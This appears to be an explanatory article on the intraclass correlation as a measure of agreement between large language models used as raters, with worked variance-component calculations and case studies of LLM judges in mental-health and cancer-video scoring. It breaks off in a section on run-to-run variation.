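# The Intraclass Correlation as a Test of Agreement Between Large Language Models

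## Scoring the same items with several language models

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how closely several raters agree when they score the same items. Here the raters are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the items may be essays, transcripts, job tasks or other models' answers. An ICC near 1 means that a score depends almost entirely on the item, so it hardly matters which model a researcher uses. An ICC near 0 means that the score depends on the choice of model and on chance, so a second model's score would provide almost no confirmation of the first.

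Researchers now use LLMs as raters in many fields, mostly because a model can read in a day what would take a team of human coders months. In education, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade the same short answers. In finance, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models rate 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer questions from analysts, for *Same Text, Different Numbers*. Labour economists ask models how much of a job generative AI could help with. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from nine models for 44 work activities in 25 groups of occupations for *Nine Raters, One Index*, and *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averaged the scores of eight models. Models also judge the output of other models, and *When Can We Trust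 LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used the ICC to compare these LLM judges with human judges.

Most studies that measure something with an LLM use only one model. As Boustanifar and Mansouri point out, this assumes that the choice of model does not materially affect the result. Researchers can test that assumption with the ICC.

### Items in rows, models in columns

The test needs a table with one row for each item, one column for each model, and a score in every cell. The numbers below come from *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), a paper on human raters that is still a standard reference. Its example had four judges and six targets, relabeled here as models and items.

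| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Item 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Item 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Item 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Item 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Item 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Model mean | 7.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Model 1 gave Item 1 a score of 9, but that is not enough to show that the essay is excellent. The other models gave it 2, 5 and 8, and Model 1 gave no item a score below 6. Part of the 9 therefore reflects Model 1's tendency to give high scores. The four models' scores still have a good deal in common. Item 5 has the highest or joint highest score from every model, and Item 2 is not among the better essays by any model's scores.

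### The score equation

To say how much of a score belongs to the item and how much to the model, statisticians split it into four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + model effect + residual

Boustanifar and Mansouri use the same equation for their earnings calls. For item *i* and model *m*, and leaving out their index for the quantity that the models rate, it reads

$$\text{Score}_{im} = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_m + \varepsilon_{im}$$

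The overall mean, μ, is the average of all the scores, which is 5.3 in the table. The item effect, α, is the difference between an item's mean and the overall mean, which is +0.7 for Item 1. The model effect, γ, is the difference between a model's mean and the overall mean, which is +2.4 for Model 1 and −2.8 for Model 2. The residual, ε, is what remains of a score after subtracting the other three terms. The 9 in the first cell is the sum 5.3 + 0.7 + 2.4 + 0.6, so 2.4 of its 3.7 points above the overall mean come from Model 1's high scoring and only 0.7 from the essay.

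A residual can also be larger than the item and model effects. Model 4 is lenient too, yet it gave Item 2 only a 2, which is 5.3 − 2.3 + 1.4 − 2.4. The item is weak (−2.3), the model is lenient (+1.4), and the model was unusually harsh on this item (−2.4). One possible reason is a *model-by-item difference*, a lasting tendency of Model 4 to score Item 2 differently from the other models. Another is *run-to-run variation*: the same model might return a 4 if given the same prompt again. With only one score in each cell, the residual includes both and they can't be separated, as Shrout and Fleiss note for human judges.

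Model effects occur in practice even when models' scores are highly correlated. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* reports correlations of about 0.90 between pairs of models, but on a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 2.16 from GPT, 2.08 from DeepSeek and 1.99 from Qianwen. On average, a student would score slightly higher with GPT as the grader.

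Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used three models to score occupations for their exposure to AI. It could largely set model effects aside, because a model that gives higher scores does so for nearly every occupation, which leaves the order and the gaps much the same. But the same effects make a count of highly exposed jobs unreliable. The nine models used by Henseke and colleagues ranked jobs similarly, yet the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

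The equation describes single scores. The ICC concerns the whole table, and for this it needs the *variance*, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. It is the average squared distance from the mean, except that in a sample statisticians divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of values. If the item effects, the model effects and the residuals are independent of one another, which the method assumes, then their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. The ICC is the item's share of that total:

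$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{model variance} + \text{residual variance}}$$

Shrout and Fleiss report a coefficient of 0.29 for the table above. Less than a third of the variation in the scores comes from the items, although the items rank in a broadly similar order in all four columns. The coefficient is low because the formula includes the model effects in the denominator. This version is called *absolute agreement*, or ICC(A,1). A second version, called *consistency*, or ICC(C,1), leaves them out.

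### What "true score" means

The numerator of the formula is often called true-score variance, a name that can be misleading. The term comes from classical test theory, the early twentieth-century account of measurement error in psychology, which treats every observed score as a true score plus an error, X = T + E. In this theory, *reliability* is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Loosely, it is the degree to which repeating a measurement under the conditions of interest would give the same result. The ICC is a reliability coefficient of this kind, where repeating the measurement means scoring the same items with a different model.

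The T in the equation is what Shrout and Fleiss call the "so-called true score", the mean across many repeated ratings of the same target. When the raters are LLMs, an essay's true score is the average score that many models would give it. If all of them overrate long essays, a long essay's true score is higher than the essay deserves, but the ICC is still defined in terms of that score.

Henseke and colleagues split the item's part of the score into two terms, one for the task's actual exposure to AI and one for a deviation common to every model. Both terms enter all nine columns in the same way, so no calculation on the table can separate them. If the models share an error, it is counted in the item variance and raises the ICC.

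A measurement's *validity* is how well it captures what the researcher wants to measure, which is separate from its reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is perfectly reliable because its readings are consistent, even though they are all wrong.

There is some evidence that LLMs can be like this thermometer. Of the thirteen measures that Boustanifar and Mansouri studied, sentiment (how positive or negative a call sounds) had the highest agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between models. But the average of the seven models' sentiment scores correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), pairs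 of small models reached ICCs between 0.60 and 0.81 with each other but stayed below 0.20 with human raters. Neither result proves that the models were wrong, because word counts are crude and human graders make mistakes, but both show that models can agree well with one another and poorly with other ways of scoring the same items.

Boustanifar and Mansouri call agreement between models necessary but not sufficient for validity. This seems right for LLM scores as a class, because if the score changes with the model, "the LLM's score" does not measure anything definite. But it does not hold for individual models. If one of seven models scored sentiment perfectly and the other six scored at random, the ICC would be close to zero, yet the one good model would still be valid. A low ICC is therefore a reason to distrust an arbitrary choice of model, but it does not show that every model is bad.

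### Where the coefficient comes from, and its neighbours

The ICC originated in the study of family resemblance. Fisher (1925) distinguished two ways to correlate measurements of pairs of brothers. Sorting them into elder and younger and giving each group its own mean yields an *interclass* correlation, while treating all brothers alike and using one common mean yields an *intraclass* correlation. He showed that the intraclass correlation is the fraction of the total variance due to what family members have in common. Half a century later, Shrout and Fleiss set out how to use the coefficient for raters, with the target in place of the family and its ratings in place of the brothers, and distinguished six forms of it.

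Fisher's distinction is also the difference between the ICC and the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's *r*, which gives each column its own mean and its own spread. Suppose that one model scores five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second model always scores three points higher: 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Pearson's *r* is exactly 1. The two models never once agree on a score. For absolute agreement, the item variance is 2.5, the model variance is 4.5 and the residual variance is zero, so ICC(A,1) is 2.5 / 7, or 0.36. The same ten numbers give very different values under the other common coefficients:

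| Coefficient | Made for | Value for the ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | numbers, two raters | 1.00 |
| Consistency, ICC(C,1) | numbers, two or more raters | 1.00 |
| Absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) | numbers, two or more raters | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, squared distances | ordered categories, two raters | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | almost any data, two or more raters | 0.05 |
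| Cohen's kappa | unordered categories, two raters | −0.09 |

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend treating a consistency ICC that is higher than the absolute-agreement ICC as a sign of systematic differences between raters. Pearson's *r* alone would have hidden this gap. The research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that studies reporting correlations tended to show somewhat higher values than studies reporting weighted kappa, and attributed this to correlation measuring association rather than exact agreement. Exact agreement is usually what matters in grading. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) explains that absolute agreement requires scores to be interchangeable, so that a student would get essentially the same grade from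 any of the graders.

Cohen's kappa is for labels such as "pass" and "fail". It takes the proportion of items on which two raters agree, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two models agree on 80% of answers and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Kappa makes little sense on a numerical scale, because it treats 4 against 5 as just as complete a disagreement as 1 against 5. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*, a handbook chapter, adds that two competent people who weigh the same person will seldom get identical figures, so exact matches and chance matches are not useful concepts for measurements on a continuous scale. Weighted kappa partly fixes the equal treatment of disagreements by penalising each one according to its size. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, weighted kappa with squared distances as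 the weights is an estimate of the ICC, which is why 0.31 and 0.36 are so close.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses a distance measure that suits the data, which can be labels, ranks or numbers. In the example, the squared difference is 9 within each item and averages 9.4 between two of the ten scores picked at random, so alpha is barely above zero. The calculation doesn't take into account which model gave which score, so a constant difference between two models lowers alpha more than it lowers ICC(A,1).

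Alpha's great practical advantage is that it tolerates empty cells, which are common when each human annotator does only some of the work. LLMs leave few empty cells; Boustanifar and Mansouri requested 177,086 scores and failed to get a usable number for only 98. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) chose the ICC over a rank correlation for a nearly full table in which the same raters scored every item and the numbers themselves were of interest.

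## Calculating the coefficient and choosing its version

A small table is enough to calculate every version of the ICC by hand. Suppose that three models score five items on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Item 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Item 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Item 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Item 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
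| Model mean | 5.0 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Model C has the highest mean score, 7.6. The models rank the items in much the same order, but Models A and C score Item 5 highest, while Model B scores Item 4 highest.

The standard method is *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in a table among its sources. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the fifteen scores and their overall mean of 6, which is 56. The item means are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points away from 6. The squares of these distances add up to 10, and each item mean averages three scores, so the items account for 3 × 10 = 30 of the 56. The model means are 1.0, 0.6 and 1.6 points away from 6. The squares of these distances add up to 3.92, and each model mean averages five scores, so the models account for 5 × 3.92 = 19.6. The remaining 6.4 is residual variation.

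It would be misleading to compare these sums directly, because they come from different numbers of independent values, or *degrees of freedom*. Five item means have four degrees of freedom, since the fifth follows from the other four and the overall mean. Three model means have two, and the residuals have 4 × 2 = 8. A sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom is a *mean square*:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Long-run average of the mean square |
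|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 30.0 | 4 | 7.5 | residual variance + 3 × item variance |
| Models | 19.6 | 2 | 9.8 | residual variance + 5 × model variance |
| Residual | 6.4 | 8 | 0.8 | residual variance |

Item means differ because the items differ, but also because the residuals within a row don't cancel out completely. The item mean square therefore contains some residual variance, and subtracting it leaves three times the item variance. The same step works for the models:

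$$\text{item variance} = \frac{7.5 - 0.8}{3} = 2.23 \qquad \text{model variance} = \frac{9.8 - 0.8}{5} = 1.80 \qquad \text{residual variance} = 0.80$$

The three components add up to 4.83. The versions of the coefficient differ in which components go into the denominator and whether any of those are divided by the number of models.

### Agreement or consistency

Absolute agreement has all three components in the denominator, and consistency leaves out the model variance:

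$$\text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 1.80 + 0.80} = 0.46 \qquad\qquad \text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 0.80} = 0.74$$

The notation comes from *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996). Its letters are unrelated to Models A and C.

If the items are essays and the pass mark is 6, Model A passes two, Model B three and Model C all five, so 0.46 is the appropriate figure. A teacher who only wants to find the two weakest essays would pick Items 1 and 2 with any of the models, although Model C gives Items 2 and 3 the same score. For that purpose, 0.74 is more appropriate.

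A manual entry for a statistics program, Stata's *icc*, contains a good illustration of how quickly a level difference lowers ICC(A,1). The data, from McGraw and Wong's paper, are the IQ scores of ten adopted children and their biological mothers. Each family is an item, and mother and child take the place of two raters. Both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points, and ICC(C,1) is 0.71 however large the gap between their means. ICC(A,1) is 0.72 when the children average 3 points more than the mothers, 0.62 when they average 9 points more, and 0.49 at 15 points. A gap of one standard deviation costs about a third of the coefficient. (At 3 points, ICC(A,1) comes out slightly above ICC(C,1). This happens when two means are closer than the residual variance alone would lead one to expect, so that the estimated model variance is a little below zero.)

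Consistency is also stricter than agreement on ranks. If one model scores five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the rankings are identical, but ICC(C,1) is 0.80 because the gap between the two models' scores grows from item to item. The mental-health benchmark *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* describes ICC(C,1) as rank agreement regardless of scale. That description is too loose, because the coefficient also falls when one model spreads its scores more widely than the other.

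### One-way or two-way

The calculation so far assumed that the same three models scored every item. This is a *two-way* design, with items and models as separate sources of variation. In a *one-way* design, each item has its own set of raters. AgreeStat points out that the same table of numbers could come from either design, since "Rater 1" may be a different person in each row. LLM scores could come from a one-way design if a service sent each request to whichever models were available and didn't record which ones answered.

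Without a record, there are no model means to calculate. The model and residual sums of squares merge into one, 19.6 + 6.4 = 26, with ten degrees of freedom, and the mean square within items is 2.6. The one-way coefficient is

$$\text{ICC(1)} = \frac{7.5 - 2.6}{7.5 + 2 \times 2.6} = 0.39$$

This is lower than ICC(A,1), although both versions count level differences as disagreement. In a one-way design, an item can get a high mean simply because lenient models happened to score it, so the formula subtracts the variance that this would add to the item means. The estimate of item variance falls from 2.23 to 1.63. The difference of 0.60 is exactly the model variance divided by three, which is how much the mean of three randomly chosen models would vary. When the same models scored every item, the choice of models did not create differences between the item means, so the subtraction is a mistake.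 Stata warns that a one-way model applied to two-way data will generally underestimate the ICC. For the table of four judges in the previous section, the one-way model gives 0.17 instead of 0.29.

Studies that send every item to every model should therefore use a two-way version. A one-way design offers no choice between agreement and consistency, because a model's average level has no meaning if the models change from row to row. If each model instead scores a separate batch of items, an ICC between models cannot be calculated, because, as AgreeStat notes, different raters must score the same subjects.

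Some studies fall in between, for instance when an expensive model scores only a sample of the items. Stata's command drops every item that at least one model did not score, which can discard most of the data. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022) wrote *Updated guidelines on selecting an ICC for interrater reliability* partly because earlier guidelines did not cover such incomplete designs. In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, they compared three methods and preferred to estimate the variance components by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable. This method works even when some models have not scored every item.

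### One model or the mean of several

Researchers who have scores from three models often average them. The average is more reliable than a single model's score, and its coefficient follows from the variance components. Every model's score contains the same item effect, so averaging leaves the item variance unchanged. The model effects and residuals differ from model to model and partly cancel out, so their variance in the mean of three models is a third of what it was:

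$$\text{ICC(A,3)} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + \frac{1.80 + 0.80}{3}} = 0.72 \qquad\qquad \text{ICC(C,3)} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + \frac{0.80}{3}} = 0.89$$

It is possible to get from the single-model value to the average without knowing the components. Let *s* be the item variance and *e* the sum of everything else in the denominator. The single-model coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{s + e}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad e = s\,\frac{1 - \rho}{\rho}$$

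For the mean of *k* models, *e* shrinks to *e*/*k*. Putting the expression for *e* into the new ratio makes *s* cancel:

$$\rho_k = \frac{s}{s + e/k} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\rho}{k\rho}} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, named after two psychologists who published it separately in 1910. With ρ = 0.46 and three models it gives 1.39 / 1.92, or 0.72, as before. The same single-model value would give 0.81 for five models and 0.90 for ten, so each added model raises the coefficient by less.

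Solving the formula for *k* shows how many models a researcher would need for a target value ρ\*:

$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1 - \rho)}{\rho\,(1 - \rho^*)}$$

In the example, a reliability of 0.90 requires four models (3.2 before rounding up) if only consistency matters, and eleven (10.5) for absolute agreement. The number required rises quickly as single scores become less reliable. In an example from Stata's manual, the judges' single-rating coefficient is 0.17, and about 44 judges are needed to reach 0.90.

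The derivation depends on the errors of different models being independent, so averaging does nothing to reduce an error that they all share.

An average coefficient applies only to the mean of the models' scores. If a paper reports 0.89 for the mean of three models, a reader who scores new texts with just one of them gets a reliability of 0.74, or 0.46 if the absolute level of the scores matters. Readers can easily overlook this because the average version sometimes appears under another name. ICC(C,k) is identical to Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient for questionnaires, so an alpha calculated with models in place of questions describes the average and is higher than the coefficient for a single model.

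### A sample of models or the only ones of interest

Statisticians call raters *random* if they are a sample from a larger population and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. If the three models are random, the ICC estimates agreement among models in general, and another researcher could use different models and expect similar agreement. The result applies only to these three models if they are fixed.

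The distinction affects how an ICC is interpreted but not how it is calculated. R Documentation's *Intraclass Correlations (ICC1, ICC2, ICC3 from Shrout and Fleiss)*, the help page for a function in the statistics language R, quotes McGraw and Wong on this point. Stata prints the same estimates and confidence intervals in either case.

Neither description fits LLMs very well. Researchers don't draw models at random from a population. They take the best-known ones they can afford, and these may have a good deal in common, from training text to design. According to AgreeStat, a coefficient for raters who are not a random sample cannot apply to raters outside the experiment. But hardly anyone is interested only in the three particular models tested, especially when their developers will replace them within a year. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should "seldom (if ever)" treat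 raters as fixed. This seems the better position for studies of whether the choice of model matters, because they concern models that the researcher might have used instead. The population is vague, however, so a result can at most support a claim about models of roughly the same kind and date. A school that has licensed two models and will use only those is one of the few clear cases for treating them as fixed.

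According to Stata's manual, the average coefficients cannot be estimated with fixed raters if the raters also differ in how they score particular targets. LLMs are quite likely to have lasting differences of this kind, so a researcher who wants to report the reliability of an average has a further reason to treat the models as random.

### Ten versions, six formulas and two sets of names

Shrout and Fleiss named each of their six forms with two symbols. The first is 1 for a one-way design, 2 for a two-way design with random raters, or 3 for a two-way design with fixed raters. The second is 1 for a single rating or *k* for a mean of several ratings. McGraw and Wong distinguished ten forms, but six formulas cover all of them. In the table, MS stands for a mean square. Its subscripts are *I* for items, *M* for models, *R* for the residual and *W* for the variation within items. The number of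 items is *n*, and the number of models is *k*.

| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_W}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_W}$ | 0.39 |
| ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_W}{MS_I}$ | 0.65 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_R}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_R + \frac{k}{n}(MS_M - MS_R)}$ | 0.46 |
| ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_R}{MS_I + \frac{1}{n}(MS_M - MS_R)}$ | 0.72 |
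| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_R}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_R}$ | 0.74 |
| ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | $\frac{MS_I - MS_R}{MS_I}$ | 0.89 |

The lowest of these values is "poor" and the highest is "good" by the mental-health benchmark's labels, even though all of them come from the same fifteen scores. An ICC is therefore close to meaningless unless its version is reported.

In Shrout and Fleiss's older naming system, case 2 combines random raters with absolute agreement, and case 3 combines fixed raters with consistency. A researcher who picks ICC(3,1) because the three models are the only ones of interest has therefore also chosen to ignore level differences, perhaps without noticing. In the example, this choice raises the value from 0.46 to 0.74. Software defaults can have the same effect. Stata defaults to absolute agreement for random raters and consistency for fixed ones, so adding "mixed"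 to the command changes the result for Shrout and Fleiss's table from 0.29 to 0.71. McGraw and Wong's system separates the choice between random and fixed raters from the choice between agreement and consistency, and its four extra versions are the combinations that Shrout and Fleiss left out.

Some recent work on LLMs mislabels the coefficient. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate the answers of ten models and reported an agreement of 0.84 between the raters, calling it "ICC(2,1) for consistency". But ICC(2,1) is the version for absolute agreement, so it is unclear whether the raters agreed on the level of the scores as well as the differences between answers, or only on the differences. If 0.84 measures consistency, some raters may have been much harsher than others without lowering the coefficient.

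The reference material also contains errors. R Documentation states that ICC2 removes mean differences between judges, although its formula for ICC(2,1) includes them, and its definition of ICC(3,1) wrongly includes a rater variance. Its formulas for calculating the coefficients are correct. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a review for health researchers, reports that papers often give too little detail about their ICCs and that authors seem to misunderstand how to select them. A reader can sometimes check the label against the data. If raters have clearly different means and the coefficient is still very high, it is probably a measure of consistency or of an average.

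### What five items can show

The values in the table are estimates from five items, and five other items would have given different values. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the study were repeated many times with new items, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true value.

For ICC(C,1) the calculation starts from the ratio of the item mean square to the residual mean square, *F* = 7.5 / 0.8 = 9.375. If the items did not differ at all, this ratio would be around 1. The coefficient depends on the data only through *F*:

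$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{F - 1}{F + k - 1} = \frac{8.375}{11.375} = 0.74$$

It is therefore enough to find an interval for *F* and convert both ends. The conversion uses the F distribution, which describes how much such ratios vary by chance. Its upper 2.5% point is 5.05 with 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, and 8.98 with 8 and 4. Dividing 9.375 by 5.05 gives a lower limit of 1.86, and multiplying it by 8.98 gives an upper limit of 84.2. Then

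$$\frac{1.86 - 1}{1.86 + 2} = 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{84.2 - 1}{84.2 + 2} = 0.97$$

With five items, the whole interval lies above zero, which is enough to show that the models agree better than chance, but it is too wide to show whether the agreement is weak or nearly perfect. Absolute agreement is even more uncertain, because the estimate of the model variance adds error. The more complicated formula for ICC(A,1) in Stata's manual gives an interval from about 0.00 to 0.90.

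Adding items narrows the interval for the consistency coefficient considerably. If fifty items had produced the same mean squares for items and residual, the interval for ICC(C,1) would run from about 0.62 to 0.83. AgreeStat recommends adding items rather than raters once there are about five raters. With 140 ratings in total, for example, 28 items and five raters give a narrower interval than 14 items and ten raters.

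This advice needs a qualification for LLM studies, which often have thousands of items and only a few models. If the same three models had scored 500 items, with the same variance components as before, the interval for ICC(A,1) would still run from about 0.06 to 0.70. The item and residual variances would be known quite precisely, but the model variance would still be estimated from three means, with two degrees of freedom. A fourth model could be as lenient as Model C or far more lenient, and adding items would not show which. The number of models therefore limits the precision of any claim about models in general.

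Items become scarce again when the comparison is with human raters, who are slow and expensive. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate the ICC between an LLM judge and humans when a researcher can afford human scores for only 5 to 50 texts. They warn that at this size the variance can make an unbiased estimate "practically uninformative". Their method draws twenty random subsets of texts and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its agreement with them over the full collection. People then score only that subset. In tests with five judges and fifteen sets of human scores, the error in the estimated ICC was 26.7% smaller than with a random subset. The method helped less in deciding whether a judge's ICC exceeded a threshold of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. In the trials where only one of the two methods classified the judge correctly,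 it was Metric Match 50.8% of the time, barely more than half.

### Human and model judges of mental-health advice

The mental-health benchmark is a good test of these choices because it reports ICC(C,1), ICC(A,1), confidence intervals and level differences. For each of 1,000 messages from people asking for help, it has one human reply and nine replies from different LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety. Four LLM judges scored the same replies, and the study compared each judge with the experts, leaving out any scores that a judge gave to models from its own family.

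| Judge and quality | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) | Judge's mean minus experts' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini, guidance | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | 0.85 | 0.48 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o, empathy | 0.84 | 0.29 | +0.82 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.26 | 0.12 | +0.25 |

GPT-4o's scores for empathy are the clearest case of a level difference. The experts' average was 3.96 and GPT-4o's was 4.78. With two raters, a gap of this size amounts to a model variance of about 0.33, while the two published coefficients imply an item variance of only about 0.15. GPT-4o's higher scoring therefore contributed more than twice as much to the variation in the scores as the real differences in empathy did. Its scores could still help identify the most empathetic chatbot, but they could not be used to approve chatbots that score above 4.5.

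Comparing the two coefficients also helps in choosing a remedy. Subtracting 0.8 points from GPT-4o's empathy scores would remove most of the disagreement with the experts. A similar correction would do little for o4-mini's safety scores, where even ICC(C,1) is only 0.26, because the judge and the experts disagreed about which replies were safer.

These figures are imprecise, even though each judge gave 70,000 ratings. The researchers averaged each judge's scores over the 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC, so the items are the nine systems that wrote the replies, rather than the replies themselves. With only nine items, the intervals are wide: for GPT-4o on empathy, the interval for ICC(C,1) runs from 0.33 to 0.89.

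Averaging also removed most of the disagreement about individual replies. Claude's ICC for informativeness was 0.92, but the mean squared difference between its scores and the experts' was 0.83, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 points on a scale four points wide. The high coefficient shows that Claude can tell good chatbots from bad ones over a thousand conversations, but not that it can score a single reply accurately.

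### Four models and ninety videos

A study of cancer information shows that the models themselves can differ in the level of their ratings. In *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus*, Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz (2026) collected the transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about immunotherapy. Three oncologists and four models rated each transcript with several instruments. The main one was DISCERN, a set of sixteen questions about the quality of health information, with total scores from 16 to 80. One of the models, MedGemma, is a version of Google's open Gemma model adapted to medicine.

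The oncologists judged 55 of the 90 transcripts inadequate, using a rule that combined scores from the different instruments. The last column shows how many of those 55 each model would have passed.

| Rater | Mean DISCERN score | Inadequate transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three oncologists | 51.6 | – |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50.7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 62.5 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 43 |

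Yaslikaya and colleagues chose absolute agreement, which is the right version here because the scores decide whether a video reaches a fixed standard. Among the four models, ICC(A,1) ranged from 0.21 to 0.56, depending on the instrument. The values they report for the oncologists, 0.89 to 0.96, are average coefficients, which describe the mean of three experts. The models should instead be compared with a single oncologist, for whom the coefficients ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.74 for one oncologist to 0.90 for the mean of three, which matches the published figure within rounding. Even when single coefficients are compared, the oncologists were much more interchangeable than the models.

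The study does not report ICC(C,1) for the models, but its means and standard deviations show how much the differences between the models' mean scores matter. For DISCERN, the variance of a single model's scores across the videos averages about 117, which is the sum of the item variance and the residual variance. The variance of the four model means is about 56. A third of the total variance of 173 therefore comes from the leniency of Gemini and MedGemma, and ICC(A,1) could not have exceeded 117 / 173, or 0.68, even if all four models had agreed perfectly on the differences between videos.

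Leniency does not explain all of the disagreement. On the instrument that measures how understandable a video is, the model means also differ, by up to 15 points out of 100, but scores vary so much from video to video that, by the same calculation, the coefficient could still reach 0.92. The highest published coefficient is 0.56, so most of the disagreement about understandability was about particular videos. Yaslikaya and colleagues suggest one possible cause: the oncologists had the full wording of each instrument, while the models had only a summary of the criteria and the scoring rules and may have filled in the missing details differently. Subtracting 13 points from all of Gemini's DISCERN scores would bring its average into line with that of the oncologists, but a uniform correction like this would not resolve the disagreement about which videos a patient can understand.

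## Random variation between runs and lasting differences between models

In the table of five items, Model B gave Item 5 a score of 6, which is 1.4 points lower than expected from the item's mean and the model's mean. One cannot tell from a single score whether this residual is a lasting model-by-item difference or run-to-run variation. Scores vary between runs because an LLM produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from the likely ones.

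The table's residual variance of 0.8 could therefore be all lasting differences, all run-to-run variation, or any mixture of the two. The mixture determines what a researcher can do about the disagreement, because averaging many runs of Model B would remove nearly all of its run-to-run variation but none of its lasting differences from the other models.

### Repeating every request

If Model B scored Item 5 as 6, 6, 5 and 6 in four runs, the low score would be typical of it. Scores of 6, 8, 7 and 8 would point to chance. With repeated runs, the score equation has one more term:

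$$\text{Score}_{imr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_m + \delta_{im} + \varepsilon_{imr}$$

Here *r* is the run number, δ is the model-by-item difference, and ε is now only the run-to-run variation. The equation has no separate term for runs because the first run of Model A does not correspond to the first run of Model B.

Suppose that the researcher sends each of the fifteen requests four times, which gives 60 scores, and that the analysis of variance comes out like this:

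| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Long-run average of the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 4 | 29.1 | run variance + 4 × model-by-item variance + 12 × item variance |
| Models | 2 | 38.3 | run variance + 4 × model-by-item variance + 20 × model variance |
| Model-by-item | 8 | 2.3 | run variance + 4 × model-by-item variance |
| Runs within cells | 45 | 0.3 | run variance |

The four scores in a cell come from the same model and the same item, so only run-to-run variation can make them differ. Their mean square, 0.3, estimates it directly. The model-by-item mean square measures how far the cell means depart from what the item and model means predict. Without lasting differences it would also be around 0.3, but it is 2.3. Each cell has four runs, so

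$$\text{model-by-item variance} = \frac{2.3 - 0.3}{4} = 0.5$$

The old residual variance of 0.8 was therefore made up of 0.5 lasting variance and 0.3 random variance. The same kind of subtraction gives an item variance of (29.1 − 2.3) / 12 = 2.23 and a model variance of (38.3 − 2.3) / 20 = 1.80, both unchanged.

If the researcher takes the mean of *r* runs as a model's score, only the random part shrinks:

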